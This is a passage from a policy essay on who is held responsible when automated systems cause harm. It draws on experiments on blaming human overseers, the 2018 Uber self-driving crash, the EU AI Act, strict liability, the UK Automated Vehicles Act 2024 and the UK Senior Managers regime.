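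People also seem to blame an overseer who had little chance of preventing the harm. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues gave each of 250 people one of five stories about a car that drives itself for a long time and then requires the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails and the car crashes. In one story the driver watched the road throughout, and in the others they were distracted for a short or long time, either by choice or because their mind wandered.

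On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer. They recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not shift any blame to the manufacturer because of it. Drivers whose minds had wandered got about as much blame as those who had chosen to read the news.

An experiment by Douer and Meyer (2022), reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, gives weaker support. In each of 30 pairs of engineering students, one student, the actor, sorted items into intact and defective with help from an alert system while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair tried two systems, an accurate one that caught 87% of defects and a less accurate one that caught 69%.

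Douer and Meyer conclude that outside observers may overestimate a user's contribution when the system is far more capable than the user. With the accurate system, observers rated the user's responsibility at 3.1 out of 7, while users rated their own at 2.5. When asked which system the users had relied on more, users pointed strongly to the accurate one (6.2 out of 7), while observers pointed to it only mildly (5.0).

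These gaps are small, and the observers still gave the actors fairly little responsibility. The observers may also have been right. An actor who used the accurate system optimally would have contributed 12% of the outcome by Douer and Meyer's measure, but the real actors overruled it so often that they contributed 49%. The predicted bias against the actor did not clearly appear with the accurate system, the one that resembles a fast agent.

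Overseers themselves feel less responsible when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action. A support system offered some participants all six possible actions and others only four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

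Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not measurably differ from each other. But participants with one action did not hold the drone's developer more responsible to compensate. The study did not measure whom outsiders would blame. If outsiders judged as Beckers and colleagues' participants did, they would blame an overseer who did not feel responsible, and neither they nor the overseer would put extra pressure on the developer.

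Other results suggest that people do not automatically blame the human. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, which used a story about a legal decision, ratings of human responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7 as the AI's role in the decision grew. Across three studies with 628 people, *Who's to Blame?* by Meier, Wylie and Laham found that participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine.

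People may assign blame based on what someone was supposed to do, which would reconcile these results. The drivers in Beckers and colleagues' stories were supposed to take over, and they failed to. If so, an oversight law could itself draw blame to the overseer by creating a duty the overseer then appears to have neglected. But all of these studies used invented cases, and a court would hear far more about the company.

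### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), together with Chiodo and colleagues' account, gives the following sequence:

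| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg, but never correctly identifies her as a pedestrian |
| 1.5 seconds | The system first predicts a collision |
| About 1 second | The safety driver looks up from her phone |
| 0.2 seconds | The system gives its first warning |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver starts to steer |

Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the safety driver to do so. It had also turned off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Less than five months earlier, as Fortune (2019) reported, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

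The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

Only the safety driver faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on her, but Htin reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so the company did not escape all consequences. If the family had gone to trial, they could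 not have used the NTSB report, because federal law bars such reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

This case is a more mixed example of a moral crumple zone than critics often suggest. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, so the safety driver, unlike the furniture maker's overseer, had a real chance to prevent the death. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had relied for safety on a person staying alert for hours with almost nothing to do, and had then removed the colleague who might have noticed her distraction.

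Uber took its test cars off the road immediately, according to *Blind Spot*. It later made Volvo's warning and braking systems available during self-driving. At least one of these, the emergency braking, had been in the car all along. Uber also put two people in each car when it resumed tests on public roads, and told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made these changes before the grand jury charged the safety driver, so her prosecution cannot have prompted them. The death, the investigation, the publicity and the family's claim are more plausible causes.

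### Naming someone with power over the design

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that Arizona held the wrong person responsible. Someone at Uber decided to deactivate Volvo's braking system, and someone decided that one safety driver was enough. They had time to consider these decisions. If the law had required Uber to record who made them, and those people had expected to answer for the result, they might have decided differently. Green would agree about where responsibility belongs, since the proposed remedy is meant to move it from frontline staff to the leaders of institutions.

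The reply works only if laws identify such people, and the AI Act does so only in part. It is most specific about the deployer's overseer. Article 17 requires providers to have a framework setting out the responsibilities of management and staff. Someone must also sign the provider's declaration that the system complies with the Act, giving their name and function. But the signer need not be the person who decided how the agent reads a price list, and the Act attaches no personal penalty to the signature.

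The Act also divides duties between companies in a way that does not match the causes of failure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) shows this for automation bias. The provider's duty under Article 14 covers this bias, but the provider controls only some of its causes, such as the screen design and the instructions. The deployer controls others, including workload, training, the working environment and whether overseers have to account for their decisions. Yet Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read it into the deployer's duty to provide competent and trained people, but the text does not settle the matter.

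Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty as simply one of warning overseers. The software company could add a page on automation bias to its manual, and the furniture maker could have its overseer sign a statement that they had read it. Both companies would then have a document showing that the overseer knew the danger. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its warning works cannot know that the oversight is effective.

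The stricter reading would be hard to enforce. A single bad decision rarely proves that an overseer relied too much on the machine, since psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check the logs for signs of inattention, such as implausibly fast approvals.

Sometimes people will disagree about what the right decision was. Suppose a provider of recruitment software treats a result as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, and the result fails the provider's test. The employer's overseer could still judge it fair, and a court applying EU discrimination law would not have to agree with either of them. The purchasing agent is an easier case because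 nobody wanted the 6,000 orders.

A neater division of duties would not have been enough in Arizona. Uber developed the driving system, ran the tests and employed the safety driver, so no second company stood between her and the people who controlled the design, and prosecutors still charged only her. (The AI Act's oversight articles do not apply directly to cars, so the comparison is an analogy.)

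Splitting the roles could even help, because a furniture maker facing claims from its suppliers has a strong reason to point to the software company's design, while Uber had little reason to draw attention to its own. A jury has since held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash in which the driver was distracted, so an inattentive human does not always protect the manufacturer from liability. But the furniture maker would need evidence from the software company's files.

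## The case for making companies liable without requiring an overseer

Lawmakers could get the furniture maker that evidence without requiring a stop button. They could order the software company to log every purchase its agent makes, name the manager who approved the agent's release, and compensate suppliers when the agent goes wrong. These duties work whether or not anyone can step in. Advocates of direct liability conclude that a legislature that wants accountability should require it directly, instead of giving a person an impossible task and hoping that accountability follows.

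The separability argument is that companies can be made liable without requiring an overseer, and the defenders' own model supports it. In that model, what a provider saves by being careful depends on the probability that harm is traced, the fall in risk and the damages, but not on the overseer's reaction time. EU law already separates logging from oversight, so Article 12 would still require logs if the EU repealed Article 14. Dropping the overseer requirement for systems that nobody can oversee in time would end nominal oversight of those systems and leave the company with no overseer to blame.

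### Paying for carelessness or paying for harm

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was.

In theory, negligence and strict liability both lead companies to take sensible precautions. The safeguard in the earlier example cost EUR 2 million a year and cut expected harm from EUR 10 million to EUR 4 million. If victims can always prove their case, a provider that buys the safeguard under a negligence rule owes nothing for the remaining EUR 4 million. Under strict liability, it pays EUR 6 million for the safeguard and the remaining harm, which is still less than the EUR 10 million it would pay without the safeguard.

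The rules differ in whether they make the agent profitable to sell. Suppose the agent earns the provider EUR 5 million a year and has no other benefit. Under negligence, the provider keeps EUR 3 million after paying for the safeguard, so it continues to sell the agent even though the total cost to society is EUR 6 million. Under strict liability, it loses EUR 1 million a year and has to withdraw the agent or make it safer.

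Negligence and strict liability also differ in what a supplier must prove. In a negligence case, the supplier has to show what the software company should have done differently, and most of the evidence is in the company's files. Under strict liability, the supplier has to show only that the agent placed the orders and what they cost, and the supplier's own order confirmations might be enough. Strict liability could therefore raise the tracing probability even if nobody kept better records.

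The law would still have to determine which company should pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for holding liable the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned this idea into a test for courts. A court would ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. It would not have to work out the right precaution.

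The furniture maker's overseer clearly fails this test. The software company could have added a check on units once, for all its customers. The furniture maker could have capped its own spending, but only if the software offered a cap and someone knew why it was needed. If the furniture maker had switched off a cap that came with the software, the answer would probably change.

### Multiplying the damages

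Multiplied damages, which A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed in a 1998 article on punitive damages, can make up for a low chance of proof when records are poor. Suppose the 6,000 orders cost the suppliers EUR 300,000, and victims can trace only one such loss in five to the software company. Fivefold damages of EUR 1.5 million would raise the company's average payment per incident from EUR 60,000 to the full EUR 300,000.

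But companies can change the chance of proof. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites Richard Craswell's point that a simple multiplier works only if the probability of a sanction does not vary with the circumstances. If the software company deletes its logs and the chance of proof falls from one in five to one in ten, it saves an average of EUR 30,000 per incident under ordinary damages but EUR 150,000 under fivefold damages. A legislature that multiplies damages therefore has a greater need for a rule against destroying evidence. A company that a court wrongly holds liable would also pay five times as much.

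The judgment-proof problem also limits the multiplier. A company with assets of EUR 600,000 would pay only EUR 120,000 per incident on average. Records that raised the chance of proof to four in five would double that to EUR 240,000 without a multiplier.

### A promise to pay as proof of a real fallback

A company can also agree by contract to pay a multiple of the damages it would otherwise owe, and Andreas Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models why it might want to. Clients who buy AI-assisted work, such as an audit, may be paying partly for people who can step in when the AI is wrong. Clients cannot see this ability in the finished work, training records prove little about it, and it fades when the AI is good because people rarely use it. But a provider whose staff catch errors fails less often, so promising to pay for each failure costs it less than it would cost a provider with only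 nominal oversight. If the promised payment is large enough, only providers whose staff can step in will offer it.

The amount the provider must promise again depends on how likely the client is to be able to prove a failure. In a software project worth EUR 100,000, the client might normally be able to prove a failure 85% of the time. If errors shared by the two AI systems lower that chance to 51%, the provider would have to promise about EUR 196,000.

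Courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay that much. Bauer reads American law as allowing only compensation for the loss, so the promise could work there only if proof was certain. English courts allow more if a clause protects a legitimate interest, and have upheld a default interest rate of four times the standard rate. A multiple of four would be enough for the software project but not for a failure that the client had only a one-in-five chance of proving.

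In the model, English law can also get stuck allowing only compensation. Courts treat a real human fallback as a legitimate interest only if clients can tell from promises to pay which providers have one, and clients can tell only if courts enforce those promises. If providers' capital fell below 1.77 times the value of the work for long enough, for instance because insurers withdrew cover, courts would go back to allowing only compensation and would probably continue to do so long after the cover returned.

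These results are conditional. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human fallback as a legitimate interest, and calibrated the figures with values chosen from legal sources and an earlier paper rather than estimating them from a sample of contracts. Bauer also founded and runs a compliance advisory firm, which could gain if more companies worried about proving that their oversight is real. Finally, Bauer concedes that providers could avoid the courts' limit by drafting the promise as a price adjustment, which would reduce the cost of the problem to the cost of drafting.

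The model suits slow professional work better than a purchasing agent. No one could have rescued the 6,000 orders, so a promise from the software company would show at most that its agent seldom fails. The furniture maker could still usefully ask for that promise before signing, but the suppliers couldn't because they have no contract with the software company.

### Liability for humans outside the loop

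Companies more often use contracts to avoid liability. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) imagines a manufacturer that licenses AI for its factory robots and agrees to cover any claims caused by its failure to follow the manual. If the manual requires a person to supervise the robots and step in, almost any accident can count as that person's failure. Tschider calls people in this position liability shields. The furniture maker may well have signed a similar contract.

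Tschider wants American courts to stop enforcing terms that shift liability onto individuals in this way, for much the same reasons that critics oppose blaming the overseer.

The larger proposal is a statute aimed at "humans outside the loop", the people who design, train, test and manage an AI system rather than take part in its individual decisions. Developers would have to meet a safety standard that assumes nobody is available to supervise. They could rely on a supervisor only if they showed that they had designed the system to be supervised and had adequately prepared the supervisor. The software company could not have shown this for an agent that places 1,500 orders a minute, so it would have had to make the agent safe without supervision.

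The statute's separate accountability rules would require developers to name a leader accountable for safety and to keep design documents for at least ten years after release, including those for designs they rejected. Developers would also have to document their decisions about known risks, and could not use legal privilege to withhold those documents from claimants.

Injured people could then sue over a defective design. American claimants often have to describe a reasonable alternative design, which is difficult if they have never seen the existing one. Tschider would relax this requirement, and drop it if the developer had breached a duty under the statute, for example by failing to assess risks.

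Tschider would reserve strict liability for high-risk products and systems that keep learning after release. Most claims would therefore still depend on evidence about design, which makes the records essential. Under one provision, a business that licensed AI without assessing its risks would by law accept all of them. A small manufacturer such as the furniture maker could then lose its new protection against unfair contracts if it did not know how to assess an agent.

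### The UK's law on self-driving cars

The UK has passed a law that holds a company responsible without relying on a person to react in time. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car drives autonomously only if nobody is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government therefore cannot authorise a car that needs someone ready to take the wheel.

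Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, in practice a company, with general responsibility for keeping the car's driving safe and legal. The company must be of good repute and financial standing, and a public register identifies it. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can order the company to prevent similar ones, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. The government does not have to show that the company was careless.

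Under Part 2 of the Act, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. The car may ask them to take over, and the immunity ends when the time allowed for this runs out. But the person must be able to perceive the request and have enough time to prepare. The car must also keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a person who does not respond. If it fails to do that and an offence results, the person keeps the immunity. The drivers in Beckers and colleagues' stories, who had to take over immediately, had no such protection from blame.

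This immunity from prosecution does not determine who compensates victims. An earlier Act, from 2018, generally makes the car's insurer pay them first.

The British and EU laws provide for similar kinds of accountability, but attach them to different people:

| | EU AI Act | UK Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | An overseer whom the deployer assigns | An individual whom the company may have to nominate to answer for the information it gives the government |
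| Records | Automatic logs, which companies keep for at least six months | Data that regulations may require the company to collect and share |
| Documented authority | The overseer must have authority, but the deployer need not document it | A public register of the company responsible for each authorisation |
| Who pays | The provider or deployer, through fines | The authorised company, through penalties and orders to compensate |

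The British Act punishes dishonesty most severely. Anyone who gives the government false safety information, withholds information it requires, or destroys such information to keep it from the government can get up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if the hidden risk leads to a death or serious injury. This helps with the main weakness of multiplied damages, because a manager who deletes a log to save the company money could go to prison for it.

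These offences do not cover a manager who chooses a poor design and reports it accurately. The nominated individual could also become a new scapegoat. A company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions, but this does not protect the individual, who must prove a defence of their own. So a person in an office could be convicted when the company is not, although the Act requires their consent to the nomination.

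Much of the Act is not yet in operation. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that most of the rules on permits for self-driving taxis and buses took effect on 15 May 2026, and that restrictions on marketing terms such as "driverless" follow on 7 January 2027. But the government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that full implementation is planned for the second half of 2027.

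The new immunity covers only authorised cars, so it has probably not protected anyone yet. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), the service, which Wayve runs with Uber, did not use the new permit route, and its cars have private hire licences that legally require a human driver. That driver can presumably be prosecuted like any other. The Act would not have protected the safety driver in Arizona either, because Uber's test car relied on someone watching the road and would have failed the test for authorisation.

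### What the power to intervene adds

Defenders of oversight duties reply that direct liability needs most of the same infrastructure. Even under strict liability, a supplier must show whose agent placed the orders. Damages may not change a design if nobody can identify the manager who approved it, and they deter little if the company cannot pay. The British Act supports this reply because it provides for a register, data and nominated individuals, and requires companies to be financially sound. These arguments justify requiring records, named individuals and sufficient funds, but a legislature can require all three without also requiring a stop button.

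The defenders' argument from drills is also weaker than it seems. An inspector can test whether a company can stop an agent, but could test the company's records just as directly, by asking the software company to reconstruct one night's orders and name whoever approved the version of the agent that placed them. A stop drill adds only a test of whether anyone can reach the agent while it is running.

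A stop button matters when the harm is still going on. The overseer could not save the 6,000 orders, but if the agent had continued at the same rate, it would have affected another 90,000 every hour. A stop button would prevent that further harm, whereas damages might pay for it later, if the company had enough money.

The British Act keeps this slower kind of intervention. A car with nobody in a position to drive it must have a licensed operator, and the rules for operators must aim to make them responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Using such a car without a licensed operator is a crime. The government can also suspend a car's authorisation while it investigates a suspected breach.

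If accountability is the only aim, there is little reason to require an overseer who cannot react in time. The better reason to require a stop button is to limit harm that would otherwise continue. A legislature that required one for this purpose could also adopt something like the British immunity, making the overseer responsible for responding properly to the alert but not for orders the agent had placed before the alert.

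## Whether naming a responsible person changes what firms do

Defenders of oversight duties, and some advocates of direct liability, expect managers to decide more carefully if they know they may have to answer for a failure. The largest trial of that idea is in British finance, where since 2016 the most senior people in banks have had to accept personal responsibility in writing for particular parts of the business.

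Two regulators run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which followed the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave towards customers and markets. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) traces the regime to a parliamentary commission, which concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere" after finding that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

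### Statements, maps and reasonable steps

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. A chief operations officer, for example, answers for the firm's internal operations and technology. The regulators also require that certain responsibilities, such as the firm's approach to outsourcing, each be assigned to a senior manager. A responsibilities map sets out the firm's whole management structure. If a bank started using an AI system to approve loans and nobody's statement covered it, a supervisor could spot the gap before the system rejected any applicants.

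The documents matter because of a legal duty that goes with them. A regulator can penalise a senior manager if it shows that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened; and
- the manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in that position to prevent it.

Parliament was going to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the plan before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that they acted unreasonably.

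If the software company that sold the purchasing agent came under rules like these, its map would name the manager responsible for releases. After the bad night, a regulator would ask what that manager did in March, when the engineer warned that the agent never checked units. The furniture maker's overseer would probably be too junior to count as a senior manager. The duty would then fall on someone with power over the design, so the critics' description of a moral crumple zone would not fit well.

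### What managers and firms report

In early 2020 the PRA surveyed 140 firms, and 120 replied. Among those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. A smaller share of senior managers, 83%, saw an improvement in how they and their immediate colleagues worked, and 14% saw no change.

Firms most often reported improvements in procedures. About 94% said handovers between managers had improved, compared with 71% who said the same of culture and 47% of whistleblowing. Half thought the industry had become more risk-averse, and some said this was partly because they did not know how much documentation regulators wanted.

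UK Finance, the banks' trade association, heard much the same from 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, it found that the regime had made senior managers focus more on their own responsibility and made banks more cautious, but it saw less evidence of change among other staff.

Hickman and Brener's *Accountability in UK Financial Services* describes interviews with senior people in the industry eight years after the regime began. Some saw more conscientious decisions and clearer records of how managers had reached them. Others described a less welcome form of caution, a "cover your back" mentality in which managers called in lawyers or avoided risk because they feared personal liability.

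Surveys that ask about risk aversion cannot distinguish caution that prevents harm to others from caution that only protects the person responsible. A release manager who refuses to ship an AI purchasing agent without a cap on orders shows the kind of caution that defenders of oversight duties hope for. If the manager ships it anyway and asks the legal department for a memo, the memo protects the manager but does nothing to reduce the risk to suppliers.

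### What the surveys cannot show

The PRA itself urges caution about the survey, because the firms were answering their own regulator. Even honest answers would not show how firms would have behaved without the regime, because banks were also adjusting to other reforms after the crisis. For example, between 2014 and 2018 firms reported nearly 400 serious events after which they cut a responsible person's pay, but the rules on bonuses were older than the regime, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had any additional effect.

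The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked staff at its member firms, rather than the managers themselves, whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The rise is modest, the range of staff surveyed widened over the same period, and there is again no comparison with firms outside the regime.

The regime took effect for banks in March 2016, but for most asset managers and financial advisers only in December 2019. For almost four years, a researcher could have compared how complaints, fines or losses changed in the two groups. (Insurers, who joined fully in December 2018, would be less useful because they already had a similar regime.) None of these surveys and interviews made such a comparison, so they cannot show how much of the improvement the regime caused.

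*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by the economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, compares banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. New laws on married women's property shielded a wife's assets from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers had married after the change took on more debt relative to their capital and broke lending rules more often than banks whose managers had married before it. They also lost more in the depression of the 1870s, and the effect was strongest where the wife was rich.

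This is better evidence for deterrence than any of the surveys, since it measures what banks did when their managers had less to lose. It is weaker evidence for naming people, because everyone in town presumably knew who ran the bank both before and after the laws changed. The bankers responded to how much of their own money was at stake, so a modern regime may need real penalties for the people it names.

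### How often a manager pays

Penalties under the British regime have been rare. IFA Magazine's *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that the FCA had opened 64 investigations by 2023 and taken one enforcement action. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* names the manager as Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom the two regulators fined about £642,000 in 2018. Staley had tried to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblower letter, which has little to do with how a firm designs its systems.

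A later case is much closer to the purchasing agent. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and the move locked many of them out of their accounts. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes the fine as the first action for breach of the conduct rules written specifically for senior managers.

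Abarca failed before the crisis, by not getting enough assurance that the supplier running the platform was ready. Defenders of oversight duties have this kind of case in mind, because the regulator penalised a manager for poor preparation and did not need to ask how fast anyone reacted on the day. But the regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million, about 600 times Abarca's fine. His fine also came about five years after the failed migration, long enough for most managers to have changed jobs.

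Figures that the FCA released under freedom of information law suggest that most investigations of senior managers end without a penalty. Of the cases it closed between January 2022 and some point in 2024, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 without formal action. A manager already under investigation, with a 2-in-30 chance of a fine the size of Abarca's, would face an expected fine of about £5,400.

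That calculation leaves out much of what managers fear. An investigation can stall a career whatever its result, and FCA investigations closed in 2023/24 lasted an average of 42 months, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement an end of term report* (2025). A manager also needs approval to take the next senior job. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of enforcement meant the regime was failing. The academic version of their study, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), concludes that the lack of enforcement seems to matter little except as a signal.

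Firms do not seem to discipline their own senior managers often either. In the regime's first four and a half years, when there were about 7,850 senior posts, the PRA received 16 reports of action against senior managers for breaking conduct rules. The low number could reflect good behaviour or a reluctance to report colleagues.

### Keeping the duty and cutting the paperwork

The UK is reducing the regime's administrative burden. The government and both regulators consulted on changes in July 2025, and the regulators published a first set of final rules in April 2026. They proposed further cuts in October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that firms would no longer have to certify staff below the top level each year, and that some senior appointments would need only notification instead of advance approval. The FCA estimates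 that this would save firms about £230 million a year, or 53% of what the regime costs them.

A bill that the government introduced in May 2026 would take statements of responsibilities out of statute and let the regulators decide when to require them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Senior managers would keep their duty to take reasonable steps. The FCA concedes that lighter oversight could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. The reforms aim to cut costs, so they are little evidence of whether the statements were working. They could still produce useful evidence later if a failure occurs and nobody can show who was responsible.

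The Mills Review, a July 2026 report for the FCA, examines a separate problem that AI causes. According to Simmons & Simmons' summary, no respondent to the review wanted to change the accountability model. The problem arises when an AI system acts within set limits while people only monitor it. It may be clear which senior manager is accountable, but hard for that manager to show meaningful control over what the system did, and therefore to show that they took reasonable steps. CMS, in *The Mills Review*, does not expect the coming reforms to address this.

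For a system that acts in minutes, it is probably most sensible to look for reasonable steps taken before release. The manager responsible for the purchasing agent could show that somebody tested it on price lists with changed units, that it had a cap on orders, and that the engineer's warning got a written reply. None of this requires proof that a person controlled each order. Banks already have to decide in advance who owns the kill switches for their trading algorithms. Until regulators say what they expect for AI, though, managers may respond by documenting everything, as some have done under the existing rules.

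### Experiments on the person at the screen

Psychologists have tested accountability more rigorously, with random assignment and control groups, but mostly on people in the overseer's position. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students showed automation bias if they missed a problem because the aid had not pointed it out, or followed the aid's advice although more reliable instruments contradicted it. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less of this bias than those who did not.

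Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation bias: Decision making and performance in high-tech cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) reported that making some airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, and the causation could easily be reversed, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a reason not to rely on an overseer's memory when a log is available.

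An experiment on hiring most closely resembles what a company might do to comply with Article 14. In *Check the box!*, Cordula Kupfer and colleagues (2023) asked people to shortlist job applicants using an AI system's recommendations. The researchers told some participants that the system could make errors, told others that they were responsible for the decision, and gave the rest only general information. Participants who knew about possible errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but to the researchers' surprise, those who knew they were responsible did not.

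Differences between these experiments may explain the mixed results. The students expected to answer for their performance, whereas the recruiters only read that they were responsible. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and to regulators for every flight, so an experimenter could add little accountability. If this is right, stating the overseer's responsibility in a job description would affect their behavior less than requiring them to explain their decisions at a weekly meeting.

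Even the best of these results has limited value for overseeing a fast agent, because people in all three experiments had time to check the machine and could change the outcome.

The experiments also do not measure effects on a provider's decisions, because participants could not redesign the aid, delay its release or pay for another test. Researchers could learn more by giving engineers and product managers a flawed system and a deadline, telling half of them they would have to justify the release to an outside reviewer, and counting how many in each group fixed the flaw.

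### Answering for the method or for the result

Research on accountability in business decisions gives some idea of what such an experiment might find. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people have to justify how they made a decision, from outcome accountability, where only the result counts. A release manager under process accountability would have to explain which tests they ordered and why they rejected the engineer's warning. Under outcome accountability, they would be in trouble only if the agent failed, however carelessly they had released it.

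Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) studied people who had put money into a product that was doing badly and then had to decide whether to invest more. People tend to keep investing because stopping means admitting a mistake. The study found that participants were less likely to persist when they were evaluated on how they made the decision rather than on how the product did. A provider that has spent two years on an agent and learns of a flaw a month before launch faces a similar temptation to continue.

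Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), concludes that accountability makes people think harder only under fairly narrow conditions. They have to learn before they make up their minds that they will be accountable to an audience whose views are unknown to them. That audience also has to be well informed and interested both in accuracy and in how they reach the decision. People who find out afterwards mostly look for ways to defend what they have already done. Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal for a record that exists before a decision takes effect fits these findings well, unlike an investigation that starts looking for a responsible manager after an accident.

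Process accountability does not always work better than outcome accountability. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy forecast better than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time, though process accountability did help forecasters share useful knowledge. But forecasters repeatedly learn, and soon, whether they were right. A manager whose agents fail once in several years gets far less feedback, and may conclude from a run of luck that the tests were unnecessary.

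The duty to take reasonable steps is a form of process accountability, while strict liability holds the company responsible for the outcome. The two could work together, since damages give the company a reason to prevent harm and the duty gives a particular manager a reason to look for flaws. But reviewers judging a process often see only its paperwork, which encourages the symbolic compliance that Edelman found in employment law.

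### Data protection officers

Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required public authorities, and companies that handle personal data in certain risky ways, to appoint a different kind of named person, the data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it complies, and reports directly to the highest level of management. The organisation must supply the necessary resources, and may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it.

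These protections have not guaranteed that officers can do their work. In 2023, 25 data protection authorities in Europe examined the role together and received more than 17,000 replies from organisations and officers. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinated the exercise, reported in January 2024 that most answers were encouraging. It also found that some officers lacked sufficient resources or expertise, some had other duties that created a conflict of interest, and some did not report to top management. Some organisations had not appointed an officer even though the law required them to.

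A data protection officer can warn the people in charge but, unlike a British senior manager, has little personal reason to fear a fine and no power to change the system. The officer is not personally liable under the GDPR if the organisation breaks the law. The officer is also not allowed to decide why and how the organisation uses personal data, because monitoring one's own decisions would be a conflict of interest, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *X-FAB Dresden* in 2023.

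The overseer under the AI Act has more power than this over a running system, but less legal protection. Article 26 does not ban firing overseers or give them the right to report to top management. An overseer who noticed in the first week that the purchasing agent ignored units could switch it off. To get it fixed, they would have to persuade their employer to complain to the software company, where the manager who approved the release may never have heard of the overseer.

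## Whether required records prove fault and change conduct

A named manager has little to fear from a failure that nobody can reconstruct, so defenders of oversight duties also rely on mandatory records. They make two independent predictions, that a log will help prove who was at fault after an accident and that people will take more care if they know a log exists.

### What a log needs to settle a question

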